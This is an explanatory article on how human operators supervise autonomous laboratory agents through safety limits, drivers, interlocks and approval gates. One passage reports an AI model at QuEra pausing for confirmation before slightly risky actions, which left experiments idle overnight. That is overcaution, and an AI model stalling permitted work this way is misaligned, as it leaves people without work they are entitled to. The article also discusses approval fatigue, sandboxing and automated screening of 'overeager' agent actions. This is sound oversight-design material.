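# How human operators give feedback to autonomous laboratory agents and question their explanations

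## Laboratory agents and the people who supervise them

In a self-driving laboratory, software called the laboratory agent chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results inform the next choice. The operator is the person who supervises the agent, can change or stop its work, and answers for safety. Such laboratories exist mostly because the number of possible recipes grows so quickly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that even a handful of adjustable ingredients and steps gives more combinations than anyone could test one by one, so progress depends on picking the informative ones.

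King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990 and traces the modern design to two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to decide between them. Eve screened compounds for early drug discovery and used each round of results to determine the next. King was lead author on the Adam papers, so he is not a neutral historian, but he draws a useful distinction. Automated equipment becomes a self-driving laboratory only when the system also chooses the experiments and interprets their results.

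### One experiment from start to finish

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this loop from a campaign in Toronto. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one objective under one set of limits. The objective here was to find the oxidant that produces the most of a particular azo dye from p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, for a total of 28 small wells on one plastic plate. Chemists then reviewed the design. This review is the operator's first chance to act, and changes at this stage waste no materials because nobody has mixed anything yet.

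The agent next drafts its limits from the researcher's requirements: the objective, the measuring method, the injection volume, the number of injections, and the wells it may touch. The researcher approves the limits once and switches execution on separately. Both steps are approval gates, where the agent cannot proceed until a person agrees.

The agent requests a measurement of one well by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates the mixture and weighs the molecules in it. Before the instrument runs, other software checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that the request falls within the approved limits, that the sample exists, that the instrument is free and that the method is on an approved list. If any check fails, the agent receives an error message. Otherwise, the instrument runs, and a background program detects the finished file and starts the agent's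 next turn. The researcher can stop the agent at any point.

The agent interpreted the file by looking for an ion with the mass expected of the dye and comparing its signal across wells. Ranking the wells by how much had reacted would have favoured poor conditions, because some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made very little dye. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Three organic chemists reviewed the identification and found it consistent with the dye, and a reference sample that the team synthesised gave the same signals.

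Finally, the agent chooses either another well or a repeat of one that looks wrong. In the physical campaign, the researcher had asked for every well, so the agent chose only the order and the repeats. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data in a simulation, where the agent reached the best well at about its seventh injection. A random order through 28 wells would take 14.5 injections on average.

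The operator can therefore intervene at the design, the limits, the switch and the interpretation, and can use the stop at any point in between, but may not always be paying attention. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

### Two kinds of agent

What the operator is looking at depends a good deal on which kind of agent made the choice.

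Bayesian optimisation is the narrower kind. The operator fixes in advance what may vary, say the temperature of a reaction. A surrogate model, which is a statistical model fitted to the experiments done so far, predicts the result of each experiment that nobody has run yet and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. An acquisition function then combines the two numbers into one score, and the candidate with the highest score is the next experiment. One common acquisition function is

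$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted result at setting $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is its uncertainty, and $\kappa$ is a number, chosen by a person, that sets how much an uncertain prediction is worth trying.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chemist has measured the yield of a reaction at 55, 60 and 70 °C, and the model scores three new temperatures:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score, κ = 1 | Score, κ = 0.5 |
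|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 59% | 3 | 62 | 60.5 |
| 65 °C | 66% | 2 | 68 | **67** |
| 85 °C | 60% | 10 | **70** | 65 |

With κ = 1, the method picks 85 °C, where the predicted yield is lower than at 65 °C but much more uncertain. With κ = 0.5, it picks 65 °C. If the run at 85 °C then yields only 48%, the predicted yield and the uncertainty near 85 °C both fall, and the method probably picks 65 °C next.

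Suppose the solvent is ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C, and the vessel is sealed. The score doesn't account for pressure, so the method can't rule out 85 °C as unsafe unless someone has specified that limit. Its preference for uncertain regions also leads it to test conditions where people may have the least experience. Chen and colleagues explain that some extensions handle constraints, but someone still has to supply or measure each constraint.

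The other kind of agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools. A tool call is a structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as searching the literature, querying a database or starting an instrument. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs translates a scientist's experimental goal into the language of a particular robot. The laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes this translation as surprisingly slow by hand. Designers usually don't let the model control the hardware directly. In the system that *PUDA* (2026) describes, the agent picks a named command and fills in its parameters, and driver code that people have reviewed carries out the moving and heating. The agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. A language model can also call a Bayesian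 optimiser as one of its tools, which combines the two kinds of agent.

For an operator, the most important difference is probably that a language model can propose things nobody listed, while a Bayesian optimiser searches only the space it was given. At the laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that the model suggested so many new reagents in its notebook entries that the team asked it to rank them, then decided to buy those that suppliers could provide. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument protocols. The model could only fill in a plate design, which a validation program then checked for permitted reagents, volumes and controls.

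Over six months and 480 plates, the cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published figure. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose laboratory had set that figure, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Part of the drop came from the staff rather than the model, because they changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract partway through.

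### Why physical work is harder to supervise

People who supervise AI agents that write software can usually rerun a program in seconds and restore yesterday's version if today's is broken, although a program can also delete the only copy of something. People who supervise laboratory agents cannot undo a reaction. It uses up the reagents and may use up the sample, and overheating may ruin the equipment.

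Smith and colleagues found two plates with fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 shrank the volume reserved for a required buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells overfilled. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left wells with only glucose and ribose, so they produced no protein. Both designs had passed the validation program, and the team discovered the flaws after the plates had run. Two in 480 is a low rate, though it counts only the flaws that somebody noticed. These mistakes wasted some plastic and reagents, but the same mistake in a heated reactor could do much more damage.

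Results also arrive late. The protein reactions at Ginkgo normally incubated for 20 hours, and for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so a person who spots a bad idea in the data is looking at a decision made about a day earlier. The results are also noisy, and an operator who sees one disappointing result often cannot tell whether the agent chose a bad experiment or the pipetting was inaccurate. Early in the Ginkgo work, identical mixtures on the same plate gave protein yields that varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notebook entries, and Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical figure to 17% by reformulating stock solutions that precipitated or dispensed badly. In Toronto, three of the oxidant systems gave responses too close to rank, given a measurement uncertainty of about 13%.

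Biology experiments can also fail without raising an alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a roadmap preprint, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups, any of which can ruin a well-planned experiment.

A valid command can also be dangerous. In a hypothetical example, the command "transfer 5 mL from bottle 3 to vessel 7" has the right format, a volume within range and two containers that exist, but if bottle 3 holds acid and vessel 7 holds bleach, it makes chlorine gas. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for this problem, in which a language model can write an instruction that passes every format check but is physically dangerous to carry out. Conventional laboratory safety relies on a trained person nearby, such as a chemist who recognises a reaction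 that is starting to run away or a biologist who notices signs of contamination. Without that person in the room, somebody has to build their knowledge into the system beforehand, including the parts they have never put into words. The operator's work therefore moves to an earlier stage, when there is less to observe.

### AutoDNA

The most ambitious recent attempt to hand a whole workflow to agents is AutoDNA, which Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user asks for a molecular biology experiment in ordinary language. Several language-model agents then divide the work of searching the literature, choosing reagents, designing the protocol, writing the code that runs the instruments and analysing the results, and they adjust the next steps based on those results. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, a Chinese news report,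 the builders packaged each instrument as a service with a plain-language description of what it can do and a uniform way to call it, so the agents don't need details specific to each instrument model.

In the main demonstration, the system wrote digital data into DNA, stored it, sequenced it and recovered the message. According to the team's own figures, given in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), the demonstration involved more than 20 kinds of instrument and 11,382 instrument operations, and the recovered data had no errors.

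*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) identifies a fair amount of work that people did in the paper. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All the demonstrations involved nucleic acids, with no cells or animals. Preparing the laboratory still took expertise, but the person typing the request no longer needs to have it. That is convenient, but it also means that the requester may be badly placed to notice when a plan is wrong.

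The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks made the sharpest criticism, in an interview with *Nature* that Turner quotes: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation steps and a way to monitor and pause running experiments. Chen seems to be proposing additions rather than disputing the criticism.

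Lucks seems right about the gap, but keeping a person "in the loop" cannot mean having them approve every operation. Approving 11,382 operations at ten seconds each would take almost 32 hours without a break, and few people would still be reading what they approved by the second hour. It is more useful to ask which few decisions need a person's full attention.

In his *Nature* commentary, also quoted by Turner, James Zou distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the machine. But such a simulation would presumably pass a well-coded experiment that nobody should do. To catch that, someone has to assess the experiment's purpose before it starts.

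### Who can judge what

"The operator" is therefore often several people, whose knowledge overlaps less than one might hope. No controlled study seems to have tested how best to split the job between them, so the following is an inference from who did what in these laboratories.

The scientist who requested the experiment knows its purpose and can judge whether the objective is right, whether a proposed condition makes scientific sense and whether the data support the agent's conclusion, at least within their own field. Sometimes outside researchers are needed to check the conclusion against the data. In 2023, A-Lab's team reported making dozens of new materials at the self-driving laboratory, which is part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how the team's paper needed a correction after other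 researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

The instrument specialist knows what the machines do when they receive a command. Two wells in the Toronto campaign gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed sample transfers. A chemist might take a missing signal to mean that the reaction didn't work, while someone who maintains the instrument would first want to know whether the needle drew up any liquid. The Ginkgo staff who traced scattered results to over-concentrated stock solutions were doing this kind of work, which required more than knowledge of protein synthesis.

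The safety officer judges whether the work should happen in this room, with these quantities and these people nearby. They consider incompatible mixtures, exposure, waste, which organisms are permitted, and the misuse that Zou discusses. They may be unable to read a chromatogram, and usually don't have to, but they need to see the plan before the agent carries it out. They also need to see it again if the agent proposes a reagent that was not on the original list, since their earlier approval did not cover it.

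In a small university group, one person may hold all three roles. The trade publication GEN describes a future company laboratory staffed by scientists and a lab manager, with much of the hands-on work automated. That may well be efficient, but it would leave one or two people to judge the chemistry, the machine and the hazard, possibly in the middle of the night when the agent stops to ask for input.

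## Setting safety limits before a run

A safety constraint is a condition that an experiment must not violate. People in a laboratory mostly express these conditions as advice, such as "keep the solvents away from the hotplate" or "do not let it get too hot", and a trained colleague knows roughly what they mean. Software can only compare numbers or look up a name in a list. Before a run, the operator therefore has to turn the advice into numbers and lists, and decide which software or hardware will check them. Most published work on this consists of designs, and the tests on real instruments are few and small.

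### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is an equipment range, such as the lowest and highest temperatures a heater may be set to. The safe range often depends on another setting. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reaction that has to stay below its solvent's boiling point. The range might run from 10 to 100 °C in water, but only to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. An operator who enters 10 to 100 °C for the whole campaign has allowed tetrahydrofuran at 90 °C. Most Bayesian optimisation tools of the time had the same problem by default, because they treated every combination of the listed settings as available.

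Limits on quantities need to cover totals as well as single values. Two additions of 0.6 mL both pass a limit of 1 mL per addition, but together they overflow a 1 mL well. The overfilled wells at Ginkgo came from this kind of error. A quantity limit can also cover a whole room. *Safe-SDL* suggests writing the fire code's caps on stored chemicals into the same set of rules.

Chemical compatibility is harder to check, because the result depends on what is really in each container. A compatibility matrix is a table that records whether each pair of chemicals may be mixed. It would block the acid and the bleach from the earlier example if the software's record of bottle 3 is right. If someone refilled the bottle with a different chemical and forgot to update the record, the mixture could still pass the check. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents at self-driving laboratories, including mistaken materials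 that led to incompatible mixtures. The order of steps can matter as much as the pair of chemicals. Water poured into concentrated acid can boil and spit, so it is much safer to pour the acid slowly into the water. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes an early system, CLAIRify, that included constraints on the order of steps in its task planning.

The operator can restrict methods and reagents by listing either what the agent may use or what it may not. A list of what is permitted is usually the better default for a language model, because it also excludes anything the operator wouldn't have thought to forbid. The Toronto campaign used such a list for its instrument methods.

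A run budget caps the experiments, reagents or hours an agent can use. It limits how often the agent can repeat a mistake, but it can also change how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored data with a budget of 28 injections, enough for every well. The agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at its 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter budgets. They ran the 28-injection replay only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, an operator who sets a generous budget may get a slower search.

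Some limits should make the agent ask the operator rather than refuse, for example when it wants to use a new reagent or work at a larger scale than anyone has tried. If nobody writes these conditions down, the agent has to guess when to ask. At QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers, Anthropic's model Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night. *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the trial by the consultancy noze, reports that QuEra's team preferred this to an agent with too little caution. A written list of when to ask might have kept the caution and prevented some of the overnight pauses.

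All of these can be hard limits, which rule an experiment out, or soft ones, which only make it less attractive. Safety limits should almost always be hard. *LabBuilder* (2026), which generates laboratory layouts, illustrates the problem with soft ones. It scores "keep flammables away from heat" by distance. Each pair of items gets full marks at or beyond a minimum distance, proportionally fewer below it, and none under a second, lower threshold. The final score averages the three worst pairs. This is a reasonable way to rank layouts but would be a bad safety limit, because a layout with one solvent bottle right beside a burner and every other pair well apart would still score 0.67 out of 1.

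### Limits inside the optimiser

With Bayesian optimisation, the operator can build a limit into the choice of experiments. In Hickman and colleagues' method, the user writes a constraint function, a short piece of code that classifies a proposed set of conditions as "feasible" or "infeasible". The optimiser draws random candidates, discards the infeasible ones, and improves the rest in small steps according to the acquisition function. It stops improving a candidate as soon as a step would make it infeasible. A second version mixes and mutates the candidates, and moves any that land outside the limits back to the boundary. The team tried both versions on mathematical test functions and the method on two simulated chemistry problems, but not in a working laboratory.

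An optimiser of this kind may well propose experiments right at the operator's limit, because the best permitted score is there if yield is still rising at that point. The operator therefore can't assume that the agent will rarely approach the limit, and the limit has to include any margin for error.

The constraint function also checks only the conditions the optimiser selects, so it cannot detect if a heater set to 65 °C overshoots to 75 °C.

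Known constraints can come from safety, the hardware or a researcher's preference, such as avoiding a catalyst that usually gives poor yields. If all three are in one function, a chemist relaxing a preference could accidentally change a limit that keeps the vessel from bursting. The safety limits should probably be in a separate file that fewer people can change.

### Where a limit can sit

Suppose the operator decides that a heater must never be set above 70 °C. The operator can put that rule in four main places, and it fails differently in each.

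The prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives, is the easiest place to set a limit. The agent will mostly propose plans that comply, which saves time. But the limit gives no protection if the model overlooks it, converts a unit wrongly or loses track of it in a long conversation. PUDA's "skills", text files that can describe which commands and parameters are safe, have the same weakness. *Risks of AI Scientists* describes an early alternative, in which ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, used a safety tool to review the user's request. This can catch a request for a nerve agent, but a harmless request can still produce a dangerous plan.

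A plan validator is a separate program that checks the plan before anything moves. It works even if the model ignores its instructions, but it fails when nobody wrote the relevant rule or when the plan is wrong about what is in the vessel. In Toronto, Liu and colleagues counted 12 refusals or deferrals among 465 tool calls. Software on the laboratory server stopped nine of them: one attempt to inject before the researcher had enabled execution, two attempts to create a campaign that already existed, three identical repeated calls and three requests for wells already in the queue. A service on the instrument's own computer stopped the other three because another session was using the instrument or its queue was full. It makes sense to check those conditions on that computer, which has the most current information.

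About 20 minutes after approving the limits for the same campaign, the researcher wanted every well measured, which meant raising the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Nothing bad happened, but when a validator reads its limits from a record, any person or program that can edit the record can change those limits. The agent should not have that permission, and the system should log who made each change and when.

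Liu and colleagues describe the Toronto checks as "operational rather than chemical". They suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that several of them helped develop, to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. They have not yet combined the two systems, so a campaign like theirs still relies on the reviewing chemists to think of the chemical hazards themselves.

The third place is the device driver, the code that translates a command into the device's own signals. A limit there applies even to requests that bypass the validator, such as those from a colleague's old script that is run directly. It also applies when an agent packages its commands into a script that then runs without it, which the designers of some systems encourage for long or fast operations. An instruction in the agent's prompt has no effect while such a script is running. However, a driver usually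 has information about only one device. The heater's driver can reject 85 °C in every experiment, but it can't reject 75 °C only when the vessel holds tetrahydrofuran, unless someone passes it that information. A driver that crashes may also leave the heater at its last setting.

An interlock is a device or program that blocks a dangerous action whatever the agent requests. A hardware interlock, such as a thermal switch that cuts the heater's power, keeps working even if the computers crash. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of rupture disks and relief valves, which open under excess pressure without any control software. However, a hardware interlock responds to only one physical quantity at one threshold, often chosen to protect the vessel rather than the current sample. It can also fail along with the software it is supposed to back up. If the switch and the heater's driver both depend on the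 same temperature probe, a loose probe disables both.

An important limit therefore belongs in several of these places, usually with different values. The planning software should be the first to reject an unsafe plan, and the hardware should act only when everything else has failed.

### Writing limits into the driver

*PUDA* sets its main safety boundary at the driver. Before a command reaches the hardware, the software checks that the command exists and that all required inputs are present, of the right type and within the permitted range. The agent's list of commands comes directly from the driver's code, so an engineer can review in one place everything the agent can ask a device to do.

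A coding agent may help revise a driver between experiments, although the new version needs review and a restart before anyone uses it. The operator therefore needs to check the driver's limits again after a revision. According to the paper, PUDA doesn't certify that the chemistry or every possible command is safe. That depends on range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and people. Several laboratories have used the system, but the paper reports no test in which someone tried to get a dangerous command past the checks.

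The Model Hardware Standard starts from what operators know about their devices. Anthropic opened a preview of this specification, which began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Each device gets a driver with simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The driver also has tags, where users describe in ordinary language what the code doesn't show, such as a robot arm's weight. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver then generates a reference file for the agent to work from, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

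This is attractive because the person who knows the hazard often can't program, and their knowledge otherwise stays in a manual or in their head. But it also hides the step in which the agent translates their words into a limit. Suppose a biologist tells the interviewing agent never to run a centrifuge "above 4,000", meaning revolutions per minute, and the file records 4,000 times gravity. The file would look fine, but in a rotor with a radius of 10 cm it would allow almost 6,000 revolutions per minute.

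Anthropic's announcement doesn't say who should check the limits. The interviewing agent is a poor candidate because it may not recognize which question it failed to ask. Anthropic also says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, since the model learns about the physical world through text and images. The instrument specialist is the obvious person to do the check. They could compare each limit with the manual, then test it with nothing hazardous loaded by requesting one value just inside the limit and one just outside. If the driver accepts the value outside the limit, the limit is written down but not enforced.

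In the trials' one safety test, a team at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, according to noze. This is encouraging, but the test was small and covered only faults in the state of the equipment, not an incorrect limit in the reference file or an incompatible mixture. As of 29 August 2026, the specification, its security model and any conformance test suite were still unpublished.

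### What Safe-SDL proves and what it proposes

*Safe-SDL* tries to put all such limits into one mathematical form. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions under which the car is supposed to drive itself. For a laboratory, let $x$ stand for the whole state of the room: temperatures, pressures, positions, the contents of containers and the progress of the experiment. Each limit becomes a function $c_i(x)$ that is zero or negative when the limit holds. The domain is the set of states where every limit holds:

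$$C = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{for every } i\}$$

A temperature limit of 78 °C is written as $c(x) = T - 78$. A ban on mixing acid and bleach can be a function that equals 1 when both are in the same vessel and 0 otherwise.

The framework addresses the Syntax-to-Safety Gap with a domain check, which tests the state that a command would produce, whereas a format check tests only the command itself. The domain check narrows the gap only for hazards that somebody has written down, so the operator's list of hazards still matters as much as the mathematics.

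A state can also be inside the domain and about to leave it. For this, Safe-SDL uses control barrier functions, an existing tool from control theory that restricts how fast a system may approach a limit. In the simplest version for a temperature ceiling, the condition is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number that a person chooses. With invented values of $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute and a ceiling of 78 °C, the mixture may warm by 2 °C per minute at 58 °C, but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 76 °C. If the agent asks for faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest setting that satisfies the condition.

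A system that starts below the ceiling and always satisfies the condition provably never crosses the ceiling. This guarantee holds only if the model of the equipment is accurate, readings are continuous, and there is enough control to slow the heating when necessary. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no setting satisfies the condition and the guarantee does not hold. Laboratory commands also arrive one at a time rather than continuously, so Safe-SDL adds a protocol that locks the equipment, simulates the whole path from the present state to the requested one, and checks that path against the limits. Only then does it execute the command and confirm the result.

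The evidence that all this works in practice is thin. Safe-SDL cites tests in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards, which supports the need for safeguards but doesn't show that these ones work. The manuscript is Version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to later versions. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that takes up the idea by encoding container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility as rules for a simulation to check before execution. This suggests that other designers find the format usable, but it isn't evidence that the format prevents accidents.

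### "Do not let it get too hot"

The earlier example of the ethanol reaction in a sealed vessel can show what the translation involves. Because of the pressure, the safety officer has decided that the liquid must never go above its boiling point of 78 °C. All the other numbers here are invented.

The system can't wait for a reading of 78 °C before it acts. The probe may read 1.5 °C too low. About 20 seconds pass between the liquid reaching a temperature and the heater switching off, and at the heater's fastest rate of 6 °C per minute the liquid warms by another 2 °C in that time. The heating block then stays hot for a while and adds 2.5 °C more. The system therefore has to act at

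$$78 - 1.5 - 2 - 2.5 = 72\ {}^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

| Part of the rule | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Temperature of the liquid (not the heating block), in °C |
| Limit | 78 |
| Margin | 6 in total, for sensor error, delay and leftover heat |
| Action point | 72 |
| Sensor | A probe in the liquid, with a reading every 5 seconds; a missing reading counts as too hot |
| Response | Cut the heater's power, stop all pumps, keep stirring and cooling, alert the operator, and wait for a person before restarting |

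The heater drifts by up to 3 °C around its target, so the plan validator should refuse any target above 69 °C. Otherwise normal drift would keep triggering the response. This limit rules out the 85 °C that the optimiser ranked highest and still allows 65 °C. It also rules out 70 °C, and the chemist has already run the reaction at that temperature without trouble, so they will probably ask for a smaller margin. A better probe, with an error of 0.5 °C, would avoid that argument by raising the action point to 73 °C, which would make 70 °C available again.

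A probe that slips out of the liquid is harder to detect, because it still gives a valid reading of 25 °C and the heater stays on. A separate cut-out on the heating block, with its own sensor, protects against this.

Suppose the agent keeps the target at 60 °C but adds all the catalyst at once. This passes every check so far. The reaction then releases heat, and the liquid warms by 60 °C per minute instead of 6. In the 20 seconds after it passes 72 °C, it reaches 92 °C. Cutting the heater's power hardly helps because most of the heat comes from the reaction, and stopping the pumps does nothing because the catalyst is already in. A wider margin can't fix this, because at that speed the action point would have to be 54 °C, which is below the target temperature.

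*Safe-SDL* presents a very similar case as a documented intervention. An agent asks to inject a catalyst all at once, a simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The published timeline doesn't name the reaction, so the case is better read as an illustration than as evidence. The remedy is still sound, but it limits a different quantity, the rate of addition.

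Someone still has to choose that rate, which requires a measurement of how much heat the reaction releases and a chemist's judgement about what to add slowly. A catalyst already in the vessel keeps working after the pump stops, so it may be safer to start with all the catalyst and feed in one of the reagents. The reaction then stops releasing heat soon after the feed stops, provided the reagent reacts as it arrives. If the mixture is too cold, the reagent builds up and can react all at once later, so the rule also needs a minimum temperature.

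## Approving plans and actions

An agent can stay within every safety limit and still propose a plan that answers the wrong question or uses up the last of a sample. An approval gate lets a person catch such a plan before it runs. Designers can put a gate before every action that changes something, before a whole campaign, or only before the riskier actions. The evidence on how these choices work comes from one campaign on a real instrument, several simulations and benchmarks, and programmers' experience with coding agents.

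The plan that runs has to be the plan that the person approved, wherever the approval gate is placed. A language model might write "heat to 65 °C" in its summary and put 75 °C in the command. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes schema-gated execution, which Strickland and colleagues designed partly to prevent such mismatches. A schema is a form with fixed fields and permitted values. The model can discuss the user's aims freely, but no action runs unless it fits the form. The paper's own design has the same goal, but its model only states what the user wants in a structured format, and ordinary code then writes the workflow. In both designs, 75 °C would still pass if it is a permitted value. The operator therefore needs to read the form or the workflow itself, because the machine never receives the summary in the chat.

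### Approving every change

In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) connected a language-model agent to the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), which schedules the instruments in an automated laboratory. The agent has more than 40 tools. It can read information, such as the status of a run, without asking, but the user has to approve every operation that changes something, such as submitting an experiment or commanding a device.

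When an operator must approve every tool call, how closely they oversee each experiment depends on how much each tool does. In one demonstration, the user asked for a campaign of 30 colour-mixing experiments in a virtual laboratory. The agent loaded the laboratory, registered the protocol and submitted the campaign in only a few tool calls, and approving the last one released all 30 experiments. If each tool had performed a single pipetting step, the same rule would have produced hundreds of approval requests.

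The gate also did little about the error the EOS team saw most often, the agent making an assumption instead of asking. On four colour-mixing prompts, 97% of 65 first attempts were correct, and one of the failures mixed colours without fetching a beaker. A crystallisation campaign was harder. The agent optimised only yield, while the existing platform it was supposed to reproduce also optimises purity and impurity rejection. The agent also varied the shaking speed, which that platform holds constant. A plan like this can pass every format and range check, and a user would have to know what was missing to refuse it.

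Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent with a tool for asking the scientist questions. The prompt didn't specify any objectives, so the agent asked for them before writing the protocol. Answering such questions seems a better use of the operator's attention than approving or rejecting a finished plan.

Entering the crystallisation protocol by hand takes about 3,800 clicks and keystrokes, compared with about 140 with the agent's help. However, entering the protocol by hand makes the user look at every step. EOS draws the agent's protocol as a diagram that the user can inspect and edit, which should help them review steps they did not enter. The team worked only with simulated laboratories and left a usability study for later, so it is unclear how closely a busy scientist would read the diagram.

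### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched with a rule much like the one in EOS: it could read files freely but needed permission to write files, run commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This loss of attention, called approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of the launch.

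The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, an attentive user would have approved the same share. To judge the users, one would also need to know how many requests they should have refused and how many of those they did refuse.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how well an operator catches unsafe requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests during a campaign, 2 of them are unsafe, and the operator approves all the safe ones. At first the operator catches an unsafe request 90% of the time, so the expected number of misses is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. After the operator tires, they catch only 50%, and the expected number rises to 2 × 0.5 = 1. The expected approval rate barely changes, from 99.1% to 99.5%.

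| | Attentive operator | Tired operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests caught | 90% | 50% |
| Expected misses | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 19% | 75% |
| Share of all requests approved | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The chance of a miss is calculated as if the operator judges each request independently. Expected misses rise fivefold, but the approval rate rises by less than half a percentage point, so a laboratory that tracked only the approval rate would see almost no difference between the two operators.

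Fatigue may take another form in a laboratory, where requests can arrive many minutes apart. An operator who has to approve one injection every fifteen minutes is more likely to be in another room when a request arrives, leaving the instrument idle, than to approve it without reading.

### Approval by level of risk

Anthropic reduced permission prompts by 84% with a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer in which the agent can work without asking. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its own workspace, but it has no network access by default.

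Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to prefer watching for problems over checking each step. This may work for software, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but in a laboratory, interrupting the agent after it has added the wrong reagent is too late.

The closest scientific example of approval by risk is Mozi, a system for computational drug discovery. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide its tools into those that read databases, those that run computations and those that write or change files. The software removes from each agent's list any tool outside its role, so an agent that searches the literature cannot start a computationally demanding simulation, however it interprets its instructions. People review the work at checkpoints where uncertainty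 is high, because errors carry forward. If the system picks a form of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, every later computation is wasted, even if someone carefully approves each one.

Nothing physical happens in Mozi, so a mistake mainly wastes computing time or produces bad science. A laboratory would have to rank actions differently, probably by whether they can be undone, how bad the worst outcome is, and whether they have been done before. Reading a temperature needs no approval. A series of identical measurements on a plate with plenty of sample can share one approval. Heating a new mixture should have its own approval, and a request for a reagent that wasn't on the original list should go back to the safety officer.

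The hard part is sorting the requests. In the invented example, suppose software clears 180 of the 200 requests as routine and passes the other 20 to the operator. If both unsafe requests are among the 20, and the shorter list lets the operator catch 90% of unsafe requests again, the expected misses fall back to 0.2. But if the software classifies one unsafe request as routine, nobody reviews it, and the expected misses are 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, slightly more than when the tired operator reviewed everything.

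The sorting rule therefore needs more careful review than any single plan, and the agent shouldn't classify its own requests. Anthropic has automated part of this sorting in Claude Code's "auto mode", which approves safer actions without asking and stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. A fixed rule for each type of command would be easier for an operator to inspect, but the danger can depend on what each container holds, as with the acid and the bleach, so the rule must also use the record of container contents.

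### One approval for a whole campaign

In the Toronto campaign, a single approval of the limits covered every later measurement within them. This gives the agent considerably more autonomy than requiring approval before every injection would, even with the same model. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents in this way, by the largest feedback loop they can complete without mandatory human intervention.

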